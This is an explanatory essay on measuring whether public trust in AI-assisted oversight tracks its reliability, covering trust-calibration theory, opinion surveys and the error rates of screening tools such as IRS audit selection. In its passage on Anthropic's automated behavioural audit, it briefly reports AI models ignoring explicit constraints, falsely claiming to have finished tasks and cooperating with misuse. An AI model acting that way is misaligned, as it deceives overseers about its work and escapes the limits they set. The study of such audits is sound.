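# Measuring whether public trust in AI-assisted oversight tracks its actual reliability

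## What does it mean for trust to match reliability?

AI-assisted oversight is supervision by a regulator, a public agency or an AI developer in which an AI system does part of the checking. Public trust in such oversight is the expectation, among people who cannot check for themselves, that the overseer will do its job well. Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in machines for decades, mostly among pilots, plant operators and others who use the machines themselves. Members of the public, however, rarely see what the machine produces, and their trust may vary with the quality of the oversight or with something else, such as how official it looks.

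Some overseers are agencies that screen files. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, so that staff can review them. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says staff will make all the decisions, while critics worry about bias, transparency and stress on claimants. A month earlier, the department had denied using AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, in a written answer to a member of parliament (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because a review only checks whether a claim is correct.

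The other kind is a developer that uses AI to test AI. In July 2026 Anthropic described its model Claude Opus 5 as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", where aligned means roughly that the model does not deceive people or help them do harm. The online summary *Automated Behavioral Audit* explains that one AI model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios and another scores what it does. Each tested model goes through 2,300 sessions, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Anthropic's statement is a safety claim, which is a developer's public statement that an AI system, or the checks on it, meets some standard of safety. The oversight in this case is the audit. A careless audit can clear a model that is in fact safe, so trust in the model is different from trust in the audit.

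### Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the most cited definitions of trust in the field. It defines trust as an attitude, in which a person expects that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a claims officer opening only the files that a screening model flags. Lee and See separate the two because behaviour also depends on things other than trust. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on.

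Experiments also find a gap between the trust people report and how they behave. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which people say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. It also cites a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Inferring trust from behaviour is even harder with citizens. A claimant who sends the department her bank statements for a review has not shown that she trusts it, because she has no real alternative.

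Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust software, because it has no good will to depend on. This objection applies less to AI-assisted oversight than to a chatbot, because oversight includes people who are accountable for the result.

Reliability is how often the whole oversight process, people and AI together, reaches the right result, and error rates are the evidence for it. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, point out that a human may compensate for a biased component, and that a perfectly working component does not guarantee a trustworthy system. If the benefits model picks claims well but staff approve whatever it suggests without checking, the department's oversight is less reliable than the model's test scores suggest.

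Trustworthiness includes reliability but also honesty, fairness and accountability, the qualities that make trust deserved. An agency could identify false claims very accurately but refuse to explain how it chose them. Someone who trusts the agency less for that reason is judging its trustworthiness correctly, even though her trust is lower than its reliability would justify. Any comparison of trust with error rates alone will count her as too suspicious.

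### Level, resolution and specificity

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the trusted system can do. Lee and See plot capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal represent calibrated trust, points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent undertrust, which they call distrust.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches capability, but they argue that it also needs resolution, meaning that it should differ where capability differs. Suppose three agencies catch 60, 75 and 90 percent of the wrong claims that reach them. One citizen trusts each of them at 75 on a hundred-point scale, so her average is exactly right but her trust has no resolution. Her neighbour gives them 40, 55 and 70. He is 20 points too low every time, but his trust tracks reliability, meaning that it rises and falls with reliability whatever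 its average level. (This comparison assumes that 75 points of trust means the same thing as catching 75 percent of wrong claims, which is hard to establish.) The neighbour is arguably better placed, because adding 20 points would correct all his ratings, while hers can't help her tell a good agency from a bad one. People do seem to differ in this way. Lee and See cite studies in which some operators' trust changed substantially with the capability of the automation and others' hardly changed.

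Specificity, the remaining part of their scheme, concerns what trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function of a system according to how well it works. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from one occasion to the next, not just changes in the long-run average. Anthropic's later report on its model Mythos 5.1 illustrates how reliability can vary across behaviours. The model did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 on the automated audit. It was more willing to cooperate with misuse, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. No single level of trust in "Anthropic's models" could match all of these results. A similar issue arose when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5 and reasoned that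 Fable 5 would be similar because the two share an underlying model. That inference is plausible, but it deserves a little less confidence than a test result.

### Why the right level can be luck

Two people can trust an agency to the same, correct degree for different reasons, and only one of them may be responding to how good the agency is. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) offer a causal test for this difference. They treat trust as always being trust in a contract, meaning a specific behaviour that a person expects of the system, such as correct answers or equal treatment by race. The system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract, and trust is warranted only if this ability causes the trust. Warranted trust would therefore fall if someone damaged the system.

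Their example is a model with a good interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the two are correlated across many products. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would keep trusting it if it got worse. Her trust is unwarranted, even while the model is excellent and makes no mistakes in her use. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws the same distinction, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted, although most warranted trust will be appropriate.

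The same thing could happen at a public agency. Suppose a well-funded department buys an accurate screening model and a reassuring website. Citizens trust the department because they like the website, and their trust happens to be about as high as the department's error rates justify. Then budget cuts end maintenance of the model and its accuracy falls, but the website stays up and trust doesn't change. A survey taken before the cuts would have found well-calibrated trust without revealing that the match was accidental.

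Jacovi and colleagues propose an experimental protocol for measuring how much of people's trust in a system is warranted. Researchers measure trust, change the system's real trustworthiness (by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with something that is always right), then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. But someone whose trust is always 30 points too high may still lower it when the system gets worse, and the protocol would count that trust as warranted. It tests whether trust responds to reliability, so whether the level of trust is right has to be checked separately.

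Contracts also help with a confusion peculiar to oversight, where people may trust the same institution to do different things. Taxpayers want the benefits department to catch wrong claims, while claimants want it to leave correct ones alone. If the department keeps one of these contracts and breaks the other, the question "do you trust it?" has no single right answer, even for someone who is both a taxpayer and a claimant.

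### Operators and the public

Lee and See had operators in mind, who sit in front of the machine, see at least some of its failures and can usually take over by hand. Knowles and Richards argue that almost none of this applies to citizens. "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI," they write, and they criticize the standard account of trust stage by stage. To form a belief about a system's trustworthiness, a person needs expertise and the chance to keep watching it, but people often do not know that an AI took part. Accepting a risk requires some understanding of it, and acting on trust or distrust requires a choice. A claimant who dislikes the department's model can hardly take her claim to a different department. Her distrust therefore has no consequences for the department, which removes one of the usual pressures on an untrustworthy supplier to improve.

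On this view, people trust an institution, meaning the rules that organisations must follow and the bodies that enforce them. People similarly trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the job title. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public does not need to understand AI systems, or even to trust particular ones, as long as somebody with the skill, resources and authority examines them.

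Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) disagree, holding in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that a user who does not understand how a system works has no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. That seems right for a student using a chatbot, but it is much less convincing for a claimant under review, because a good grasp of machine learning would not tell her how often this department makes mistakes. Still, the institutional answer has a weakness. Knowles and Richards look to regulators and auditors to vouch for AI systems, but when those bodies use AI for part of their own checking, the public's trust has to match their reliability as well.

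### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) describe the steps from a system's real qualities to a person's opinion of it. Their trustworthiness assessment model starts with facts about the system, such as its accuracy, and the person's own standards. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which the facts meet those standards, so it can differ between people. In their example, two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want a skin-cancer classifier to be right 90 percent of the time. The classifier is right 95 percent of the time on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin, so it is trustworthy only for the patient with light skin.

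People cannot directly observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so they judge it from cues such as a published accuracy figure, a crash, a company logo or a colleague's remark. They trust the system if its perceived trustworthiness passes a threshold, which is lower for people with a trusting disposition. Whether they then act on that trust depends on what is at stake.

The chain can break in four places. The first is relevance, because a cue must correlate with the real quality. In the case of the written answer on benefits, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what proportion were upheld. The department denied that any model makes such referrals. It added that benefit fraud stood at 2.2 percent, against a peak of 3.0 percent in the financial year ending 2022, and called this proof of "strong controls". The figure is a weak cue to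 the reliability of the department's checks. Fraud can fall for reasons unrelated to checking, and a fraud rate doesn't measure how often reviews target people whose claims were right.

Relevant cues must also be available. Comparing the share of AI-selected claims that turn out to be wrong with the share among randomly picked claims would be far more informative, but only if somebody publishes the figures. People then have to notice the cues, and they may miss a crucial number behind a faint hyperlink. Finally, they have to use the cues properly. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people give more weight to a few of their own experiences with a system than to large-scale tests, and more weight to early errors than to later ones.

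The public gets most cues second-hand. For example, a designer tests a system and reports some of the results, a certifier reads the report and issues a label, and an agency advertises the label. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and each reflects the standards of whoever produced it. Some are deliberately false, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and others are incomplete because a designer passed on only one performance measure.

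A safety claim passes along such a chain, from the scoring model to the company's researchers, then to a technical report, a launch announcement, the press and the reader. When Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Opus 5, Anthropic reported a regression, so the claim tracked the score at that link. Whether the score tracks the model's real behaviour is a separate question. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an evaluation deserves trust only if a system that cannot keep the contract would be unable to pass. Their causal test extends to the whole chain. Trust that relies on an auditor can be warranted if everyone in the chain would pass on bad news, but not if even one certifier would have issued the label regardless.

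A person can therefore use every available cue sensibly and still misjudge a system's trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues call such an assessment justified but inaccurate, and they warn against accusing people of poorly calibrated trust when the relevant cues never reached them. They are wary of the term "calibrated trust" altogether, because researchers have used it for a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, for a match between trust and some system characteristic such as accuracy, and for correct acceptance and rejection of outputs. The complaint is fair, but the term is still usable if whoever uses it states which two quantities they are comparing.

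### What each error costs

Lee and See cite cases of operators trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefits.

In public oversight, overtrust lets failures continue. People who assume that a check works do not appeal, complain or press their representatives about it, so a faulty screen keeps flagging the wrong people or clearing the wrong files until something else exposes it. Undertrust wastes oversight that works. An agency may drop a tool that beats the method it replaced, or keep it and have staff redo all its work by hand. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr,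 Enkel and colleagues, 2024) lists extra workload and micromanagement among the usual results of undertrust. Developers also have less reason to pay for careful audits if those audits persuade nobody.

The two errors may not be equally easy to correct. Liebherr and colleagues report studies in which users' trust fell more when a system got worse than it rose when the system improved by a comparable amount, and in which false alarms reduced trust more than misses did. The participants were users of automated systems, and citizens may behave differently. If they behave the same way, the effect is probably stronger in oversight, because a claimant whom the department wrongly flags knows about it and tells her friends, while a missed fraud usually gives nobody a reason to complain. Public trust could then follow the rate of false alarms quite closely and barely respond to misses.

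## How is public trust measured?

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. Pollsters ask single questions, and psychologists use longer questionnaires. Other researchers vary the description of an overseer to see whether the answers change, or observe people's behavior instead. Hardly any of these methods produce a number that researchers can compare with an error rate.

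### Single questions

The Australian government used a typical survey to measure public trust. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of survey results*, about 5,000 people rated how much they trusted government agencies "to responsibly use AI" for each of five purposes. For faster service, 42 percent expressed trust. For personalised advice and service, 29 percent expressed trust and 34 percent expressed distrust.

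A question like this is inexpensive to ask, and a government can repeat it every year. But respondents could take "responsibly" to mean accurately or lawfully, and their answers don't show which. If the 42 percent fell to 35, the cause might be a data leak or a rise in wrong decisions.

The choice of answers also affects survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys about AI in general. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer between "more excited than concerned" and "more concerned than excited". That answer drew 37 percent of respondents, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent chose good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the level of positive opinion varied with the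 wording. This is a problem for studying calibration, because overtrust and undertrust are claims about the level of trust.

Tracking is easier to study, provided the question stays the same. Pew's respondents were about twice as likely to be concerned as excited about AI in 2021 and more than five times as likely in 2026. Pew slightly revised its wording in between, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change.

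### Multi-item scales

A scale combines a respondent's answers to several differently worded items about the same attitude, so an unusual reading of one item affects the result less. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 2000) introduced the scale that researchers on AI use most often. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive".

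Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, so many later researchers reverse the scores on the unfavourable items and average all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, checked whether this works for AI. They had 1,485 people observe and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and the ratings did not fit a single line. A model with two separate factors, trust and distrust, fitted much better, and a person can be high on both. For example, a claimant may be confident that a benefits model finds errors but suspicious of the department's reasons for using it. Averaging all twelve items would give her a score near the middle, close to that of someone with no feelings about the model.

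The scale has other problems. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that it skews answers towards the positive end, which a careless reader could mistake for overtrust. Researchers also tend to reword the items but, as Scharowski and colleagues note, rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing. The scale also suits people who operate a machine better than the public. One of its seven favourable items is "I am familiar with the system", which most citizens could only rate low, whatever they expected of the department.

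Other questionnaires are based on a theory that trust depends on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. For a benefits department, the items might be "It is good at finding wrong claims", "It cares what happens to claimants" and "It is honest about its methods". Scharowski and colleagues object that such items measure perceived trustworthiness, which is a reason for trust and not trust itself. This could be an advantage when comparing the answers with reliability, because someone who distrusts an accurate but secretive agency can rate its ability high and its integrity low.

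Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected about 12,000 replies. They used language models to score each reply for warmth, competence and likeness to humans. These scores, together with the type of metaphor, explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people said they trusted AI. Metaphors are a good way to find out what people think AI is, but they don't show how often people expect it to be wrong.

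### Vignettes and behaviour

In a vignette experiment, respondents read a short description of a case, and the researcher varies its details at random. One group might read that a benefits office uses a model that is right on 60 percent of the claims it flags, while another reads that the model is right on 90 percent. Both groups then rate their trust in the office. Because the versions are assigned at random, a large difference in average trust must come from the accuracy figure. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two offices that differ in several ways at once, such as accuracy, cost and who makes the final decision. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects which office people choose.

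These designs come close to showing whether trust responds to reliability, but they tell respondents how accurate the system is, which citizens usually don't know. A person who gives great weight to an accuracy figure in a study may never see one in real life. Details in the description that have no bearing on the system can also influence people. According to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, people find the use of AI less problematic after being reminded of human failings, even though the reminder contains no information about whether the AI system is fair.

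The alternative is to observe behaviour. In advice experiments, a person makes an estimate, sees an algorithm's estimate and may then revise her own. How far she moves towards the algorithm's estimate shows how much weight she gave it. Outside the laboratory, researchers can count how many people use an optional service, comply with a request or appeal against a decision. These counts are hard to interpret. Few appeals, for example, could mean that people accept the decisions or that they do not know they can appeal.

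### The OECD's question on government AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, added a question about government AI to its 2025 survey of trust in public institutions. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports the results. Respondents read a short explanation of AI, then rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve each of six outcomes if they used AI in the future. The OECD counts 6 or more as confident, 5 as neutral and 4 or less as not confident.

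| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

More people expect AI to make government more useful and cheaper than expect government to use it properly. The share who expect better services is 11 percentage points higher than the share who expect government to protect data, and the OECD found the same general pattern across countries and demographic groups.

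The OECD also counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about. It found that 35 percent were confident about none, 25 percent about one or two, 19 percent about three or four, and 22 percent about five or six. The OECD calls the first group "very skeptical", but that label is a little strong because the group includes anyone who answered 5 to every item, as some of the 35 percent probably did. "Don't know" made up 9 to 11 percent of the answers to each item, and "don't know" and neutral answers together reached 25 percent.

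The six outcomes do not include accuracy. Fair treatment is the closest, but an agency can treat everyone equally and still make many mistakes. A different OECD survey, from 2024, included a question closer to AI-assisted oversight. In that survey, 44 percent of respondents were confident that government would use AI to assess benefit applications only when it was safe and trustworthy.

### Trust in AI or trust in government?

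The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. Yet countries where more people trust the government are not necessarily more optimistic. Both can be true. Suppose that in one country 70 of every 100 people trust the government, and 40 percent of them are optimistic about government AI, compared with 20 percent of the other 30. That makes 34 optimists per 100 people. In a second country, only 40 of every 100 people trust the government, but 50 percent of them are optimistic, as are 30 percent of the other 60, which makes 38 optimists. The second country is more optimistic overall despite having less trust, even though people who trust the government are more optimistic in both countries.

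So something besides trust in government must affect optimism across whole countries. The OECD suggests experience with digital services and cultural attitudes to technology as causes. The quality of each government's AI could be another, but the survey doesn't measure it.

Differences between individuals suggest that many people answer questions about AI based on their opinion of the government. The OECD used a regression to test which other survey answers were associated with confidence in more of the six outcomes, after controlling for age, education, country, knowledge of AI and other factors. People who expected the government to regulate new technologies well were confident in 0.75 more outcomes, on average, than similar people who did not. People who expected their country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions were also confident in 0.39 more outcomes, even though emissions have nothing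 to do with how often a benefits model is right. The OECD suggests that both answers may reflect a general view of whether the government can manage difficult problems.

A citizen who can't inspect a government's AI models can reasonably judge them by her general view of the government. She knows something about the government, and competent governments may well run better models. But her stated trust in government AI could then collapse after a scandal over ministers' expenses, even though the models work exactly as before.

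Distrust of institutions can also make AI look better. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes two routes to a favourable opinion of AI. Some people may welcome it because they trust the institutions that will manage it. Others may think those institutions are corrupt or biased and hope that a machine will be less so. The paper's World Values Survey data, from 40,960 people in 24 country samples, can't separate the two, because the survey did not ask whether respondents wanted AI to replace a particular institution. The best predictor of thinking that AI is good for humanity was optimism about science and technology in general.

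### How wording changes the answer

A person who dislikes politicians may rate AI highly just because the question compares the two. Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys with about 1,000 people in each round, includes several such comparisons. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58 percent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Asked whether an AI system or a person would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, almost 40 percent of respondents favoured the AI system and about 31 percent the person, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*. Yet when the Collective Intelligence Project asked how people would most like to handle community decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides on their behalf.

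Willingness to let AI decide is a poor measure of how reliable people expect it to be. Much of the reluctance to let AI make important decisions is about handing them to anybody. In the survey, only 8.4 percent wanted another human to decide for them, while 49.7 percent wanted to decide for themselves with an AI that explains the issues. Even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6 percent said that it should never set a criminal sentence.

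Flanders and Nungsari draw on earlier work that separates three questions: whether people would use AI themselves, whether they would let it make decisions, and whether they think it is good for society. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the others without contradiction. A headline about "trust in AI" may be based on any of the three questions.

Smaller differences in wording can matter too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. But the chatbot item was about acting in the respondent's best interests, while the company item was about doing what is right, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

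These percentages don't describe the world's population. Global Dialogues recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and 67 percent of participants in the round on community decisions were under 35. Roser left opt-in samples like this out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3 percent when it asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. The differences between Global Dialogues questions are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, because similar people answered each question.

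### Why people use what they say they distrust

Some laboratory participants say they trust an AI system but don't use it, while consumer polls show the reverse. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), which is based on daily surveys by the polling company Morning Consult, found that trust in AI was falling while use was rising. This could have several explanations that don't require anyone to be irrational.

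People's use of AI may rise while their stated trust in it falls for several reasons. Use depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the user can catch it. A person who thinks that chatbots are often wrong may still use one to draft a letter, because she can read the letter before she sends it, but she has no such check on a decision about her benefits. People also don't always choose to use AI. In the Collective Intelligence Project's index, 75 percent of employees said that they were expected to use it at work at least weekly. The survey question and the behaviour may also concern different things, since a person asked about "AI" may think of job losses or killer robots, while the AI she uses is one familiar app. And where the figures are national averages, the people whose trust is falling may not be the people whose use is rising.

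Behaviour is even less informative about trust in AI-assisted oversight, because most people who come into contact with it did not choose to. Researchers studying public trust in a benefits check or a developer's safety audit therefore have to rely mostly on what people say.

### Answers without opinions

Many people have never thought about government AI before a pollster asks about it. Some choose "don't know", but others come up with an answer on the spot that they might not repeat a month later. In the Australian survey, 57 percent said they knew little or nothing about AI, and 63 percent had little or no idea when it was in use. More than a third were neutral or unsure about trusting the government to use it responsibly.

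People who feel informed give more definite answers, but they may not know much more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works. When they judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, they got 48 percent right on average, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49 percent.

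In both the Australian and the OECD surveys, people who say they know more about AI are more optimistic about government's use of it. Both surveys relied on self-reported knowledge, so knowledge may raise trust, or confident people may just give confident answers to both questions. The OECD warns against treating its results as fully informed, stable attitudes. Surveys could reduce the problem by explicitly offering a "don't know" option and by asking some respondents the same question again a few weeks later.

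### A question with a right answer

The OECD's question is about what agencies might do in the future, so no existing system's record can show whether the public's answers are well calibrated, even if the public is perfectly informed. Answers on its scale also can't be matched to a level of accuracy. If a model is correct on 60 percent of the claims it flags, nobody can say whether a citizen's confidence should be 4, 6 or 9 out of 10.

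Gallup comes somewhat closer by asking Americans whether AI performs particular tasks better than people, about as well or worse. The share choosing "better" for helping students with homework, for example, rose from 26 to 29 percent in 2026. Researchers could check such a belief against test results. But a person who thinks AI is better than people at spotting fraud may think both are bad at it, so researchers still can't tell from her answer how often she expects the overseer to be right.

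A better survey question would ask people to estimate reliability as a number: "Of every 100 claims that the department flags for review, how many do you think turn out to be wrong?" If the true figure is 40 and the average answer is 70, people overestimate the accuracy of the department's flags by 30 percentage points. For an AI developer, the question could be: "Of every 100 test sessions in which a model misbehaves, how many do you think the company's audit catches?"

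The survey item has to specify which success rate respondents should estimate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that the department flags 100 claims, including 40 of the wrong ones. Of every 100 claims it flags, 40 are wrong, and of every 100 wrong claims, it flags 80. A respondent who answers "80" is right about the share of wrong claims that are flagged but greatly overestimates the share of flagged claims that are wrong.

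Some people will answer a numerical question with 50 because they have no idea, so the survey should also ask how sure they are. The number also leaves out honesty and fairness, so the survey still needs the integrity items. Researchers could also ask the same people about two agencies whose records differ, to find out whether they can tell which one is better.

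## How is the reliability of AI-assisted oversight measured?

Researchers can survey people about how many of an agency's flags are wrong, but they can't score the estimates without knowing the true figure. To calculate it, they need to choose which error rate to measure and have a set of cases in which someone has established the right answer. Establishing those answers is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

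### One tool, several error rates

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 files a year, 1,000 of which contain a violation. Its AI tool flags 90 percent of the files with violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No violation | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 wrong flags are false positives, and the 100 missed violations are false negatives. Sensitivity, the share of violations that the tool flags, is 90 percent. The false positive rate, the share of clean files that it flags, is 5 percent. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15 percent. Accuracy, the share of all files that the tool classifies correctly, is about 95 percent.

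The tool is about 95 percent accurate, but about 85 percent of its flags are wrong. There are 99 clean files for every file with a violation, so even a small error rate among the clean files produces thousands of wrong flags. Accuracy is a particularly unhelpful measure when violations are rare, because a tool that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on these files.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If 10,000 of the files contained violations, the same tool would make 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones, for a precision of 67 percent. If a vendor tested it on a set of files, half of which contained violations, its precision would be about 95 percent. That figure would be correct for the vendor's test, but an agency that quoted it to the public would tell them almost nothing about how often its own flags were right.

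The most useful measure depends on the citizen's position. Someone who has followed the rules will want the false positive rate, which is her chance of being wrongly flagged, here 1 in 20. If the agency inspects restaurants, someone who eats in them will care more about sensitivity. Precision matters most to someone who opens a flagged file, or hears that a neighbour is under investigation, and has to judge how likely a violation is. Someone who pays for the agency might ask whether the tool finds more violations than random inspection. Inspectors who opened 5,850 files at random would find about 59 violations, and the tool finds 15 times as many in the same number of files.

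An agency could satisfy all of these people by publishing the sensitivity, the precision, the number of flags and the number of files, from which anyone could reconstruct the whole table. They would also need to know what happens after a flag. 4,950 wrong flags may be tolerable if an official reads each file for ten minutes and closes it, but not if each flag stops a payment that a family needs for rent.

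### Why the right answers are scarce

To fill in the table, the agency needs ground truth, meaning an independently established right answer for each file. Agencies mostly investigate the files they flag, so this one would learn that 900 of its flags were right and 4,950 were wrong, but nothing about the 94,150 files it did not flag. It could calculate precision but not sensitivity. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the process being tested also determines which cases get an answer. The problem can get worse if the agency trains its next tool on the results of past investigations, because a kind of violation that the old tool always missed will not appear in the data.

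Appeals supply only a little of the missing data on errors, because they reveal some of the wrong flags and none of the missed violations. An agency that judged itself by appeals could get a perfect score by flagging nobody, even though it would miss every violation.

Inspecting unflagged files at random lets the agency estimate how many violations the tool missed, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose the agency also opens 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged files and finds five violations. Scaled up to all 94,150 unflagged files, that gives an estimate of 94 missed violations, close to the true 100. But because five is such a small count, it is also consistent with as few as 30 missed violations or as many as 220, so the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80 to 97 percent. To get this imprecise estimate, inspectors had to go through 4,995 files with nothing wrong in them and bother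 the people concerned.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is unusual in regularly auditing a random sample of tax returns. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes its National Research Program, in which examiners check the sampled returns almost line by line. The sample made up only about 2 percent of the returns the IRS audited for tax year 2014.

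Even a completed investigation doesn't always establish the truth. The IRS judges its automated selection of low-income tax credit claims mainly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that yield no extra revenue. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS counts an audit as a change if the taxpayer never answers its letters. If the IRS audits 100 returns, finds errors in 50 and nothing wrong in 20, and gets no reply about the other 30, its no-change rate is 20 percent. Among the taxpayers who replied, the rate is 29 percent.

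Some of the 30 who didn't reply probably claimed too much. Others may have moved house or failed to understand the letter. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to respond. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, GAO warned that the IRS could end up selecting the kinds of people who don't answer letters and counting those audits as successes. GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without cases where the taxpayer didn't respond. The IRS agreed, and in January 2025 said it would present three versions of the rate at its annual review that June.

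### An outside measurement of US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to study how the IRS selects taxpayers. Their paper, first released in January 2023, covers about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated a range for the true racial disparity and checked their assumptions on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records.

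The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, but this explains only part of the disparity. Among claimants alone, the IRS was still an estimated 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to audit Black taxpayers as non-Black taxpayers.

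Differences in underreported tax don't fully explain why Black claimants were audited more. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits, which don't depend on the IRS's suspicions, to divide claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants in every group.

The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing claimants to audit. An algorithm that targeted wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants at higher rates, as the real system did. When it instead targeted the largest total amount of underreported tax, it selected Black claimants at lower rates than others. The people who underreported the most tax had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black. This second approach would have found more unpaid tax from the same number of audits,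 although each audit would have cost more.

The IRS's algorithm might therefore have looked quite reliable at finding wrong credit claims while being a poor way to find unpaid tax. An error rate depends on what counts as an error, which the IRS had decided as a matter of policy. That choice probably doesn't fully explain the disparity, which was larger than differences in wrong credit claims would imply. Elzayn and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the model's data, such as proxies for child custody, predicted less well for some groups than for others.

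The measurement was only partly external. Most of the team were academics, but one author worked at the IRS and another at the Treasury, and the study required confidential tax records, which the IRS supplied.

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate in May 2023 that the agency was "deeply concerned" about the findings. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said that its own research had validated the general findings. The agency had already changed how its risk scores treated information about where children live. It promised fewer audits of the credit and said it would publish the results of two pilots of new selection methods.

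*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration, found that the division handling most Earned Income Tax Credit audits started 86,521 in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 a year earlier. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and developed two machine learning models for the pilots, but it had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

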